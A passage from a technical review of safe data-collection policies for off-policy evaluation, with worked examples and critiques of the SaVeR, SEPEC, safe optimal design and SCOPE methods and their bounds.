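| Target alternating with baseline | 0.750 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.45 | 0.223 | 112 |
| Unconstrained optimum alternating with baseline | 0.892 | 0.006 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.292 | 146 |

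The best safe split needs 3.3 times as many samples as the unconstrained optimum, and alternating between the unconstrained optimum and the baseline needs 8.3 times as many. Each use of action 2 falls short of the floor by 0.45, while action 0 exceeds it by 0.05 and action 1 by 0.15, so offsetting one use of action 2 takes nine uses of action 0 or three of action 1. Alternating with the baseline needs more samples because it offsets action 2 mostly with action 0. The unconstrained optimum rarely takes action 1, whose reward has little noise, and the baseline never takes it. Alternating with the target policy needs fewer samples because the target takes action 1 a third of the time.

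The last column shows that alternating hardly reduces the total harm of reaching a given accuracy and mostly spreads that harm over a longer test. The best safe split reduces the total by more than 60 per cent.

The constrained optimum has a formula much like the πσ rule. Write F for the floor, v for the minimum value of MSE × n, and λ for a price on safety. Then, when the constraint binds,

$$b(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,\sigma(a)}{\sqrt{v + \lambda\,\big(F-\mu_{\text{safe}}(a)\big)}}.$$

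An action below the floor has a larger denominator, so it gets fewer samples relative to its πσ weight, and an action above the floor gets more. In the example, λ is about 0.78, and the denominators are 0.28 for action 0, 0.015 for action 1 and 0.68 for action 2. λ also measures how much the constraint reduces accuracy. Lowering the floor by 0.01 while holding the safety values fixed would reduce v by about 0.008, or 7 per cent.

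### What the impossibility result rules out

Mukherjee and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that for any sample size $n$, there is a problem in which no algorithm can both satisfy the safety constraint and have regret of order $n^{-3/2}$ against the unconstrained oracle, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds even if the algorithm is given the reward variances.

Safe evaluation is still possible. In the three-action example, the MSE of the best safe split is 0.117/n, which falls to zero as n grows. But it exceeds the unconstrained oracle's MSE by 0.082/n. This gap shrinks at the same rate as the MSE, so the engineer needs 3.3 times as many samples to match the oracle, however long the test is. Without a safety constraint, an algorithm that learns the variances can bring the ratio of its MSE to the oracle's arbitrarily close to 1 as n grows.

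This follows from the earlier formula for the effect of a wrong split, in which the relative excess in MSE is the sum of (b(a) − b*(a))²/b(a), where b* is the unconstrained optimum. For the regret to be of order $n^{-3/2}$, this sum must fall at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, so the actual split has to approach b*. If b* violates the floor, every safe split is at least a fixed distance from b*. The regret therefore cannot be of order $n^{-3/2}$ in any problem where the constraint binds, including mild ones like the server room at α = 0.1, where the permanent gap is about 18 per cent.

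The published proof contains some slips that don't affect this conclusion. It sets α = 1/4 and treats the listed variances as standard deviations. It also gives 3/8 as the largest possible share for action 2, although using action 1 instead of the baseline would allow 1/2. Even 1/2 is far below the unconstrained oracle's share, so a gap of order 1/n remains.

### Testing the tractability condition

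To exclude such problems, Mukherjee and colleagues propose a tractability condition. Let $V_{\text{safe}}^{-}$ be the lowest safety value that any policy can have, and let $r = 1 - V_{\text{safe}}^{-}/V_{\text{safe}}^{\pi_0}$ be the worst policy's relative shortfall. The condition is

$$\sqrt n \ \ge\ \frac{r/\alpha}{C_\sigma\, r/\alpha - 1}, \qquad\text{with } C_\sigma\, r/\alpha > 1.$$

They define $C_\sigma$ as the largest value of b*(a|s)/B(s) over all states and actions, where B(s) is the normalising sum from the tree recursion. They state that $C_\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1.

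In the three-action example, b* gives action 2 a share of 0.888 and the normalising sum is 0.188, so $C_\sigma$ is 4.73, outside the stated range. The range makes sense only if b* in this definition means the weight πσ before normalisation, in which case $C_\sigma$ is the largest share, 0.888.

The condition does not separate easy problems from hard ones under either reading. The worst policy always takes action 2, so r = 1 and r/α = 10. With $C_\sigma$ = 0.888, the condition requires √n ≥ 10/7.88 = 1.27, so the example counts as tractable from n = 2 onwards. With $C_\sigma$ = 4.73, it counts as tractable for every n. But this same example proves the impossibility result. If action 2 instead had a safety value of 0.5, no action would be worse than the baseline and every split would be allowed. Then r would be 0 and the denominator would be −1, so this harmless problem would fail the condition.

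The cause is a sign error in the derivation. Mukherjee and colleagues start from a sensible requirement. A policy that has to run in at least $C_\sigma(n-\sqrt n)$ rounds must not exceed the number that alternating with the baseline permits, which is αn/r. For large n this means

$$C_\sigma \ \le\ \frac{\alpha}{r}.$$

They then divide an inequality by $1 - C_\sigma r/\alpha$ without reversing it, although this quantity is negative in the cases they keep. The corrected version rejects the three-action example, since 0.888 is greater than 0.1, and accepts the harmless one. It can still fail with several unsafe actions, because $C_\sigma$ reflects only the largest share. If ten actions each had a share of 0.1 and a safety value of zero, the problem would pass at α = 0.2 even though the unconstrained optimum breaks any positive floor. An engineer who knows the costs doesn't need this kind of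 condition, because they can check directly whether $V_{\text{safe}}^{b^*}$ is at least $(1-\alpha)V_{\text{safe}}^{\pi_0}$.

### The lower bound

Mukherjee and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret for problems that satisfy their tractability condition. They measure this regret against a safe oracle, which runs b* while the safety budget is not negative and the baseline otherwise, apart from some early exploration to learn the costs. When the target policy chooses uniformly among actions, their theorem states that

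$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{R}_n] \ \ge\ \Omega\!\left(\max\left\{\frac{\sqrt{SAL^2}}{n^{3/2}},\ \frac{H^2\,SAL^2}{n^{3/2}}\right\}\right), \qquad H = \frac{\alpha V_{\text{safe}}^{\pi_0} + V_{\text{safe}}^{b^*} - V_{\text{safe}}^{\pi_0}}{\alpha V_{\text{safe}}^{\pi_0}}.$$

The symbol Ω means "at least a constant times". In a one-state problem, $A^{1/3}$ and $A^{2/3}$ replace $\sqrt{SAL^2}$ and $SAL^2$.

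When b* is unsafe, the hardness parameter H is negative, and its size is the number of baseline episodes needed for each episode of b*. In the three-action example, H is about −7.8, so H² is about 60. H is zero when b* exactly meets the floor. If b* is safer than the baseline, H is greater than 1 and grows as b* becomes safer. The bound then rises even though the constraint has no effect, so H is not a good measure of difficulty in that range.

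There are two further reasons for caution. First, the theorem takes the larger of its two terms, but the proof outline takes the smaller. With the smaller term, the safety constraint could never raise the bound above its unconstrained value. Second, the safe oracle alternates, so it is not the best safe collector. In the three-action example its MSE approaches 0.292/n, and the best safe split has a regret of about −0.175/n against it, so the bound can't hold for every problem. It makes more sense as a statement about the hardest problems in a class, which is how the supporting lemmas are worded.

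### When the constraint costs nothing

The examples so far put most of the uncertainty in the harmful action. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study a common case where the opposite happens. Rewards are binary (for example, whether a user plays a recommended song), harm means lost reward, and the engineer uses importance sampling. A binary reward with average μ has variance μ(1 − μ), so μ² + σ² = μ. The best behaviour policy for importance sampling therefore chooses actions in proportion to π(a)√μ(a), which favours actions with high average rewards. Douglas and colleagues show that this policy gives a more accurate estimate and earns more reward than running the target policy.

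For example, suppose the target policy recommends two songs equally often, and users play the first 1 per cent of the time and the second 4 per cent of the time. The best behaviour policy recommends the second song two-thirds of the time. Its average reward is 3 per cent, compared with the target's 2.5 per cent, and the variance of its estimate is 10 per cent lower.

The gap can be much larger with many actions. Douglas and colleagues simulated a choice among 10,000 actions, with a target policy that chose uniformly among the ten best. Collecting 1,000 observations from only the ten actions with the highest rough reward estimates gave about the same accuracy as collecting 100,000 from actions chosen uniformly from the full set.

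This agreement between safety and accuracy has limits. The behaviour policy earns more than the target but can still earn much less than the baseline. If the baseline always recommends the second song, a tolerance of 10 per cent sets the floor at 3.6 per cent, which the policy above fails to meet. The agreement also depends on the estimator. Certainty equivalence needs samples in proportion to π(a)√(μ(a)(1 − μ(a))). For a given π(a), this is largest when μ(a) is 1/2, so if two actions have success rates of 50 and 90 per cent, it samples the worse one more often.

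### Designs that do not need to know the rewards

The first work on safe data collection for evaluation concerned one-state problems where the engineer knows neither the average rewards nor their variances, and where the safety value is the reward itself. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, and Wan and colleagues both fix a single behaviour policy in advance for the whole test, since many companies lack the infrastructure to update a policy after every observation. Both use the worst-case requirement described earlier, which reserves a share (1 − α) of each action's baseline probability.

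In safe optimal design, Zhu and Kveton maximise the smallest probability given to any action, so that the data can evaluate any policy. Their method reduces every baseline probability by the fraction α, then gives the freed probability to the least likely action until it is level with the next least likely. It then raises those two together, and continues in this way until the freed probability is used up. They call this water-filling and prove that no safe policy has a larger minimum action probability.

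In their example, the baseline is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and the policy must retain 80 per cent of the baseline's value, so α = 0.2. The reserved probabilities are 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48, which leaves 0.2 to reassign. Water-filling gives (0.26, 0.26, 0.48). The usual practice in industry is to follow the baseline 80 per cent of the time and choose at random otherwise, which gives the rarest action a probability of only 0.147. The best safe mixture of the baseline and random choice raises this to 0.205, still less than water-filling, because some of the reassigned probability goes to actions that are already common. To estimate the rarest action's average reward to a given accuracy, water-filling needs 21 per cent fewer samples than that mixture and 44 per cent fewer than the usual practice.

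With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of importance sampling for a given policy is at most

$$g\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{\min_a b(a)},$$

if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Zhu and Kveton prove a looser bound of the same kind that holds for every policy at once, which is useful when the engineer has not yet chosen a target.

**SEPEC.** Wan and colleagues design data collection for a particular question, and their method is called SEPEC, for safe exploration for policy evaluation and comparison. Their main case is estimating how much better the target is than the baseline. If importance sampling uses data from b, the variance depends on b through

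$$\sum_a \frac{(\pi(a)-\pi_0(a))^2}{b(a)}\,\big(\sigma^2(a)+\mu(a)^2\big).$$

An action that both policies take equally often contributes nothing, because its reward cancels out of the comparison. Since σ² and μ are unknown, Wan and colleagues replace them with upper bounds that are the same for every action. This leaves the convex problem of minimising the sum of (π(a) − π₀(a))²/b(a) while respecting the reserved probabilities. Without the safety constraint, the solution gives each action a probability proportional to |π(a) − π₀(a)|. They prove that the constrained solution has the lowest worst-case variance of any safe policy.

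Suppose the target in Zhu and Kveton's example is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), so that it differs from the baseline only in actions 2 and 3.

| Design with α = 0.2 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Sum to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best safe mixture of baseline and random choice | 0.205 | 0.315 | 0.480 | 0.473 |
| 80% baseline, 20% target | 0.100 | 0.360 | 0.540 | 0.417 |
| Safe optimal design | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.480 | 0.534 |
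| SEPEC | 0.080 | 0.440 | 0.480 | 0.392 |

Safe optimal design does worst here because it puts most of the freed probability on action 1, which is irrelevant to the comparison. SEPEC needs 27 per cent fewer samples than safe optimal design but only 6 per cent fewer than the mixture of baseline and target, so the mixture is not always a bad choice. To estimate the target's value alone, the engineer replaces π − π₀ with π, which happens to give the same policy in this example.

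Wan and colleagues simulated problems with ten actions, average rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a reward standard deviation of 3. Each test started with 100 logged observations and collected 500 more. Over 2,000 runs, SEPEC had a lower error than either safe optimal design or the mixture of baseline and target. It also detected real improvements over the baseline more often, and its loss from breaking the safety constraint was negligible. When the tolerance was very low, splitting the traffic evenly between target and baseline was slightly more accurate than SEPEC, as was choosing actions uniformly, but both methods carried considerable risk. The noise was the same for every action, which suits a method that assumes equal upper bounds.

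They also tested the method on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. In each trial the collector saw one of 100 images at a time and chose a digit, receiving a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. The two policies compared were a decision tree and a logistic regression, each trained on 1,000 images. With 1,000 observations per test, the methods ranked much as they had in the simulations, and those with a safety constraint had close to zero loss from violations. In a second experiment the rewards depended linearly on features of the images, so each observation provided information about many actions. There the safety constraint had almost no effect on accuracy.

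Guarding against every possible reward increases the MSE. In the three-action example with α = 0.1, the baseline always takes action 0, so SEPEC's version for a single policy must give action 0 a share of 0.9. It divides the rest equally between the other two actions because there is no reason to prefer either. With certainty equivalence, the MSE is 0.558/n, almost five times the MSE of the best split when the costs and variances are known.

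Past data can recover some of this loss. If they give a range for each action's average reward, Zhu and Kveton's problem becomes a linear program. An action may then be chosen with less than its reserved probability if other actions are certain to earn enough to compensate. In their example, if every average reward is known to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, choosing all three actions equally often is safe because it earns 0.467 in the worst case, above the floor of 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.416. Wan and colleagues handle more general sets of plausible rewards by first solving the problem with a few of them. They then add the one for which the solution violates the safety constraint most and solve again, repeating this until there are no violations. If the set comes from a 95 per cent confidence region, the safety guarantee holds only with 95 per cent confidence.

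## Collecting data when costs and variances must be learned

The convex program in the previous section requires every action's average safety value and reward variance, which engineers seldom know before a test. SEPEC does not need them because it fixes one cautious policy in advance, but that caution makes the estimate less accurate. Mukherjee and colleagues instead propose SaVeR (safe variance reduction), an algorithm that starts cautiously and changes the policy as data arrive. It combines the variance-learning method of *ReVar* with a running safety budget.

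### How the algorithm chooses each policy

SaVeR's collector starts with only the transition probabilities and the baseline's safety value. The baseline must be deterministic, which Mukherjee and colleagues consider reasonable because people designed many existing policies by hand. Average rewards and safety values must lie between 0 and a constant η. The error bounds also assume a tree MDP that meets the tractability condition criticised in the previous section.

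Before episode k, the collector computes the safety budget

$$\hat Z^{k-1} = \sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\underline V_{\text{safe}}^{b^j} \;-\; (1-\alpha)(k-1)V_{\text{safe}}^{\pi_0},$$

where $\underline V_{\text{safe}}^{b^j}$ is a lower confidence bound on the expected safety value of episode j. The bound equals the estimated safety value minus an allowance for estimation error. If the bounds are valid, the true surplus is at least as large as the budget. The budget then determines which policy to run:

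| Budget | Episode | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Any | Baseline |
| Zero or more | k ≤ √K | Exploration policy |
| Zero or more | k > √K | Plug-in allocation |

The exploration policy collects data for estimating safety values. The best allocation for accuracy samples actions with noisy rewards more often, so it may leave the safety values of actions with less noisy rewards poorly estimated. Mukherjee and colleagues allow any exploration policy that tries every action the target policy uses, and in their proof this policy chooses actions uniformly at random.

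The plug-in allocation is the *ReVar* rule, which takes the action furthest behind its desired share. For a state–action pair with T(s,a) samples, the confidence bonus on the standard deviation is

$$\beta(s,a) = L\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(SAn(n+1)\big)}{T(s,a)}}.$$

Samples from baseline episodes count towards T(s,a), so the collector doesn't repeat actions that the baseline has already covered. After each episode, the collector updates the estimates and the budget.

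### Working through the budget by hand

Suppose the baseline's safety value is 10, α = 0.1, and every exploratory episode has a safety value of 0. For simplicity, suppose also that the collector learns these values exactly. As in the earlier 100-episode plan, each baseline episode adds 1 to the budget and each exploratory episode subtracts 9.

The budget starts at zero. SaVeR requires only a nonnegative budget to explore, so it explores in the first episode. The table compares this with the conservative-bandit rule of Wu and colleagues, which checks before each step what the budget would be afterward.

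| Episode | SaVeR runs | Budget afterwards | Check-first rule runs | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploration | −9 | Baseline | 1 |
| 2 | Baseline | −8 | Baseline | 2 |
| 9 | Baseline | −1 | Baseline | 9 |
| 10 | Baseline | 0 | Exploration | 0 |

When its rule is applied as written, SaVeR breaks the constraint in episode 1 and does not satisfy it again until episode 10. If the plug-in allocation also has a safety value of 0, the same cycle repeats throughout the test, and the running total is below the floor at the end of 90 of the 100 episodes. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the algorithm as satisfying the constraint with high probability and do not discuss this case.

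The collector leaves the baseline only when the budget is at least zero, so with valid bounds the total can fall below the floor by at most one episode's shortfall, which is 9 here. A company that can run a small overdraft might accept that, but the stated constraint covers every episode. The check-first rule satisfies this constraint and still collects the same amount of each kind of data, since both rules run ten risky episodes and 90 baseline episodes. The only difference is that the check-first rule starts its risky episodes nine episodes later.

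One fix for SaVeR is to require a budget of at least $(1-\alpha)V_{\text{safe}}^{\pi_0}$, or 9 in the example, before it leaves the baseline policy. Expected safety values cannot be negative under the algorithm's assumptions, so no episode can reduce the budget by more than that. A smaller budget is enough if the data already show that the next policy's safety value is well above zero.

The example also shows that the exploration phase can end after too little exploration. With K = 100, the phase covers the first ten episodes, but SaVeR runs the baseline in nine of them and explores in only one. With K = 10,000, it explores in ten of the first 100 episodes. The 15-state tree from the *ReVar* experiments has 16 state–action pairs at its last level, and an episode reaches only one of them, so ten exploratory episodes can't cover them all. The plug-in allocation later samples some of the missed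 pairs, because it gives priority to actions with no samples. Ending the phase after a set number of exploratory episodes would be more sensible.

### When the budget is itself an estimate

In practice, the collector has to estimate the safety value of every policy except the baseline. The published budget formula subtracts the error term of a single state–action pair from the value of a whole episode, and doesn't specify which pair. A valid lower bound should account for the error in every pair the policy might visit, for example by weighting each error term by the pair's occupancy.

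A large error term can also keep the budget from recovering before the exploration phase ends. In the three-action example from the previous section, the baseline's safety value is 0.5, α is 0.1 and no action has a value above 0.6. In a test of 1,000 rounds, the formula gives an error term of 3.9 after one sample and 0.39 after 100. If the collector applied the formula literally, the first exploratory round would lower the budget by about 4. Each baseline round adds 0.05, so the budget would take roughly 80 rounds to recover, but the exploration phase ends after 31. Because safety values can't be negative, the collector can replace any negative lower bound with zero. The first exploratory round then lowers the budget by at most 0.45, which nine baseline rounds restore.

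This calculation also shows why the collector needs to know the baseline's safety value. If it instead credited each baseline round with a lower bound calculated from the same error term, the round would add to the budget only once the error term fell below 0.05, which takes about 6,000 samples, six times the length of the test. In their last two experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues let the learner use the baseline's exact value whenever the budget is negative.

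The proof requires far more exploration than √K episodes. It asks for about

$$\frac{SA\,\log\big(SAn(n+1)/\delta\big)}{\Delta^2}$$

exploratory samples, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best action's safety value and another's. In the three-action example Δ is 0.1, so a test of 10,000 rounds with δ = 0.05 would need about 6,750 exploratory samples. The exploration phase lasts 100 rounds.

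### Rare losses

Learning variances from data is risky when large losses are rare. Suppose an action usually earns 0 but loses 100 with probability 0.01. Its average reward is −1 and its standard deviation is about 10. The chance of seeing no loss in 50 samples is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent, and in that case the sample variance is zero.

Suppose the target policy is equally likely to choose this action or a second one whose reward has a standard deviation of 1. The best allocation gives the risky action 91 per cent of the samples. A collector that tries each action 50 times and then allocates the remaining samples using the sample variances has a 60 per cent chance of never trying the risky action again. In that case, it would estimate the risky action's average reward as 0 and overestimate the target policy's value by 0.5.

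This also creates a bias, because the collector stops sampling the risky action when the early results look good and continues when they look bad. With 1,000 samples in total, its estimate of the action's mean reward averages −0.4, though the true value is −1. Averaging the results of many repetitions of the whole test would not remove the error.

The confidence bonus reduces this risk. It shrinks as samples accumulate, so the collector takes the risky action less and less often but never stops entirely. The next table shows the results for a test of 1,000 samples. The second column assumes that no loss appears, and the last column gives the increase in MSE if the action is perfectly predictable.

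| Rule | Samples of the risky action | Chance of missing every loss | Increase in MSE if the action has no risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus after 50 samples | 50 | 60% | 5% |
| SaVeR's bonus, loss recorded as 100 | 194 | 14% | 24% |
| SaVeR's bonus, loss recorded as 1 | 490 | 0.7% | 96% |

The last two rows describe the same problem in different units. Dividing every reward by 100 makes the losses and standard deviations 100 times smaller but leaves the bonus unchanged, so the bonus has much more influence. The proofs account for this by multiplying the bonus by 2η + 4η², which depends on the size of the rewards, but the algorithm's definition has no such factor. The engineer should therefore set the scale deliberately. A cautious choice is to rescale rewards so that the worst plausible loss is 1.

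That caution wastes samples if the action turns out to have no risk. In the last row, nearly half the samples are wasted this way, and even after 10,000 samples the MSE would be about 90 per cent higher than necessary. The bonus also can't reveal a loss too rare to appear in the test. If a loss has a probability of 1 in 100,000, then 490 samples will miss it more than 99 per cent of the time.

Rare accidents distort the safety budget in the same way. Suppose an action has a safety value of 10 normally and 0 when there is an accident. After 50 uses without an accident, its observed average is 10, but an accident rate of up to 5.8 per cent is still plausible at the 95 per cent level. The collector should therefore assume an average of only 9.4. If the floor is 9, the collector needs 29 uses without an accident to be 95 per cent confident that the action meets it, and more if it is checking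 many actions at once.

### The bounds on error and violations

For a tree MDP, let B(s₁) be the square root of the best unconstrained variance, as in the tree recursion, and let M be the sum of B(s) over all states. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out some smaller terms, the MSE of SaVeR is at most

$$\frac{B(s_1)^2}{n} + \frac{B(s_1)^2}{n}\,(32MLSA + H_2)^2 + \frac{2(2\eta+4\eta^2)}{n} + \frac{C}{n^{3/2}}.$$

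The first term is the error of the unconstrained oracle. The second is the error added by running the baseline to stay safe, and H₂ measures how much the baseline must be run. The third accounts for the small chance that the confidence bounds fail, and the last is the error added by having to learn the variances. The constant C includes logarithms and, as in *ReVar*, grows when the best allocation gives some action a small share.

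Three of these terms are of order 1/n, and the second and third can be much larger than the first. In the three-action example, B(s₁) and M are both 0.188, H₂ is 1.67 and η is 1, so the first term is 0.035/n, the second 13.7/n and the third 12/n. Alternating between the target policy and the baseline has an MSE of about 0.22/n in the same problem. The bound therefore doesn't show that SaVeR is better than this simpler plan, though SaVeR's actual error may be far below the bound.

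The bound also applies only to very long tests. It requires

$$\frac{n}{\log\big(SAn(n+1)/\delta\big)} \ \ge\ 32(LSA^2)^2 + \frac{SA}{\Delta^2} + \frac{1}{4H_2^2}.$$

With δ = 0.05, the three-action example needs about 77,000 samples to meet this condition. The 15-state tree that Mukherjee and colleagues use in their experiments needs at least 79 million samples, or about 20 million episodes.

They also bound the number of episodes in which the estimated budget is negative. The bound's main term is

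$$\frac{H_2}{2}\cdot\frac{n}{\min_s B(s)},$$

which grows in proportion to the length of the test. In the three-action example it equals 4.4n, so it allows more negative-budget rounds than there are rounds. No bound much smaller than n is possible for an algorithm of this kind. If most of the informative episodes are unsafe, SaVeR has to spend a fixed fraction of the test recovering from them, like the 90 episodes in the hand calculation. A negative estimated budget doesn't always mean that the constraint has failed, because the estimate is deliberately pessimistic. But the bound doesn't limit actual violations to a small number either.

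The main result is that SaVeR's regret is of order $n^{-3/2}$, ignoring logarithms. Regret here is SaVeR's MSE minus an upper bound on the MSE of the safe oracle from the previous section. That bound contains the same large $1/n$ terms as SaVeR's MSE, so they cancel in the subtraction.

The theorem does not show that SaVeR's MSE is close to the oracle's. Suppose the oracle's MSE in the three-action example is 0.3/n and SaVeR's is 3/n. Both are far below the upper bound on the oracle's MSE, which is about 26/n, so the regret is negative and the theorem holds. Yet SaVeR would need ten times as many samples as the oracle to reach the same accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem in an appendix. Their lower bound on regret uses the oracle's actual MSE and their upper bound does not, so the two cannot be compared directly. They conjecture that the lower bound also applies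 to the regret used in the upper bound, but leave the proof to future work.

SaVeR still plausibly approaches its oracle as the test gets longer, because both follow nearly the same rule once the collector has learned the variances. But the oracle is not the best safe collector, so even a collector that matched it exactly could be improved.

### The four experiments

Mukherjee and colleagues compare SaVeR with its oracle and with a method called safe on-policy, which runs the target policy when the budget is positive and the baseline when it is negative. They also include SEPEC in the two one-state experiments. They plot MSE and cumulative constraint violations.

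The first experiment has one state, with a baseline action and 11 others. Each action's safety value has the same average as its reward.

| Action | Average reward and safety value | Reward variance | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.4 |
| 2 to 11 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 40 | 0.02 each |

SaVeR reached a lower MSE than safe on-policy and SEPEC as the number of rounds increased. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that the other two methods take the noisy actions too rarely and build up a large safety budget that they never use.

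The variance formula supports this explanation. The following calculation uses α = 0.25, the value in the tree and grid experiments, because the description of this experiment gives no value. It assumes that SaVeR has learned the variances and ignores the extra samples that the bonuses cause.

| Method | Share of noisy actions | Average safety value | MSE × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEPEC for a single target | 8% | 0.53 | 20 |
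| Safe on-policy | 20% | 0.57 | 8.0 |
| SaVeR's rule | 26% | 0.375 | 6.1 |
| Best safe split | 60% | 0.375 | 2.7 |

The target policy is safer than the baseline here because it takes action 1 with probability 0.4. Safe on-policy therefore never needs to run the baseline and stays well above the floor of 0.375. SaVeR uses that surplus to collect additional noisy samples, which lowers the MSE by about a quarter.

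The best safe split would more than halve the MSE again. It offsets each noisy action with action 1, which exceeds the floor by 0.525, while SaVeR's rule uses the baseline, action 0, which exceeds it by only 0.125. Mukherjee and colleagues write that SaVeR takes action 1 often enough to offset the unsafe actions. The written rule wouldn't do that, because action 1 has almost no variance and the rule returns to action 0 whenever the budget is negative. Their code may therefore differ from the rule. If so, the curves could show a better algorithm than the one in the theorem.

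SEPEC did poorly in this experiment, but it has to be safe in every round whatever the rewards are, while SaVeR can adapt and has to meet only a cumulative floor. The experiment shows the benefit of adapting under a looser requirement, so SEPEC could still suit a company that can't update its policy during a test.

The second experiment uses MovieLens, a dataset of about a million ratings that 6,000 users gave to 4,000 films. Mukherjee and colleagues simplified the ratings of 128 films by 128 users into a pattern with four groups of users, then chose 30 films as the actions. Each action's average reward is its rating. The target policy chooses each of two films with probability 0.4 and divides the remaining 0.2 among the others. Over 8,000 rounds, SaVeR again had a lower MSE than safe on-policy and SEPEC.

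The third experiment uses the 15-state tree from *ReVar*. With α = 0.25, SaVeR eventually matched the oracle's MSE. The main text says that SaVeR also beat safe on-policy, but the appendix describes the two as comparable. SaVeR, the oracle and safe on-policy had almost equal safety budgets.

The fourth experiment uses the four-by-four grid from *ReVar*, again with α = 0.25. SaVeR had a lower MSE than safe on-policy and matched the oracle, although the grid violates the tree assumption. The appendix lists the same doubtful variances as the *ReVar* paper, so the size of any advantage is again hard to interpret.

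The last three experiments have a more serious ambiguity. The appendix describes the noisy actions as having high average "cost", but in this paper a higher cost number is safer. If "cost" has that meaning here, the noisy actions are the safe ones, and the constraint would hardly restrict a collector designed to sample them. Elsewhere the appendix calls the noisy actions in the MovieLens and grid experiments unsafe, which suggests the opposite. Only the first experiment is reported with enough numbers to confirm that safety and accuracy conflict.

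Mukherjee and colleagues report that every method satisfied the constraint in all four experiments. A short breach at the start, like the one in the hand calculation, could be hard to see in a curve that covers the whole test. The experiments also don't compare SaVeR with a check-first version of itself or with the best safe policy. These comparisons would show how much safety or accuracy the algorithm gives up.

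### When the transition probabilities are unknown

SaVeR uses the transition probabilities to plan its sampling and to estimate each policy's safety value. If the collector doesn't know them, the lower bound on safety also has to account for the worst plausible transitions.

In the server room example, on the scale where the baseline's safety value is 10, suppose α = 0.1 and the collector knows the costs in the table but not the probability p that the room warms up after low fan. A policy that starts with low fan and then switches to high has an expected cost of 2 + 4p, so its safety value is 10 − 4p. The true p is 1/2, so the policy's safety value is 8 and each episode uses 1 from the budget.

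| Data on low fan | Highest plausible p | Lower bound on safety value | Baseline episodes needed per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 20 uses, room warmed 10 times | 0.72 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| 100 uses, room warmed 50 times | 0.60 | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| p known | 0.50 | 8 | 1 |

Not knowing p therefore slows the test most at the start. The calculation is easy here because only one probability is unknown. With many states, the collector has to find the worst combination of plausible transitions for each policy it considers, and the resulting bound may be very conservative.

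Chen and colleagues (2026) address uncertain transitions by designing the behaviour policy with two nested loops. The inner loop changes the simulated transition probabilities to maximize the estimate's variance, and the outer loop changes the behaviour policy to reduce it. An optional penalty keeps the altered transitions close to the original simulator's, so that the design doesn't guard against absurd cases. If the engineer can't alter the simulator, the method reweights its episodes by how likely they would be under the altered transitions. As in ordinary importance sampling, these weights can become extreme over long horizons. The method targets only variance and has no safety constraint.

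*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a learner that must learn how the system responds to actions while keeping the expected cost of the policy it runs in each episode within a fixed limit. Under the paper's assumptions, the algorithm meets that limit in every episode and stops after a finite number of episodes with a nearly optimal policy. However, it collects data only until it can identify a good policy. Evaluating a given target policy would require a different rule for what to sample and when to stop, because the target policy's value may depend on parts of the system that a good policy avoids.

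## Designing the data-collecting policy from past data

SaVeR starts a test with little information about rewards or safety, but many organisations already have logs from earlier policies. SCOPE, a method from Chen and colleagues, uses such logs to design a behaviour policy before the test begins. It adds the target-relative cost limit to Liu and Zhang's design for per-decision importance sampling, which weights each reward by the ratios of action probabilities up to that step. SCOPE uses the logs only to choose the behaviour policy and computes its estimate entirely from new episodes.

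### A single choice between two actions

Suppose an episode consists of one choice. The target policy picks each of two actions with probability 1/2. Action 1 always earns 1 and costs 1, and action 2 always earns 3 and costs 2. The target's value is therefore 2, its variance is 1 and its expected cost is 1.5. If the behaviour policy picks action 2 with probability p, the variance per episode is

$$\frac{0.25\times 1^2}{1-p} + \frac{0.25\times 3^2}{p} - 2^2.$$

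This falls as p rises from 1/2 to 3/4, where it reaches zero. But the expected cost is 1 + p, and the target-relative limit is 1.5(1 + κ).

| κ | Probability of action 2 | Variance per episode | Expected cost per episode | Total cost for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 0.575 | 0.50 | 1.575 | 80 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 1.65 | 30 |
| 1/6 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

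At κ = 0, the best policy is the target, because improving accuracy requires taking the more harmful action more often. With κ = 0.1, each episode does 10 per cent more harm, but the test needs 18 episodes instead of 100.

If the costs are swapped, so that action 1 costs 2 and action 2 costs 1, choosing action 2 with probability 3/4 reduces the variance to zero and the expected cost to 1.25. Accuracy and safety then both improve, even at κ = 0.

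These gains are specific to importance sampling. The rewards have no noise, so certainty equivalence would give the exact value after trying each action once, at a total cost of 3.

### Working backwards through an episode

With several steps, SCOPE starts at the last step and works backwards. At step t, it chooses the action probabilities in each state s by solving

$$\min_b \sum_a \frac{\pi(a|s)^2}{b(a|s)}\,\tilde r_t(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a b(a|s)\,Q^{b}_{\text{cost},t}(s,a) \ \le\ (1+\kappa)\,V^{\pi}_{\text{cost},t}(s).$$

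Here $Q^{b}_{\text{cost},t}(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ and then following the behaviour policy already designed for the later steps. $V^{\pi}_{\text{cost},t}(s)$ is the target policy's expected cost from the same state and time step. Chen and colleagues call $\tilde r_t(s,a)$ the extended reward. It is the average square of the immediate reward plus the weighted rewards that follow.

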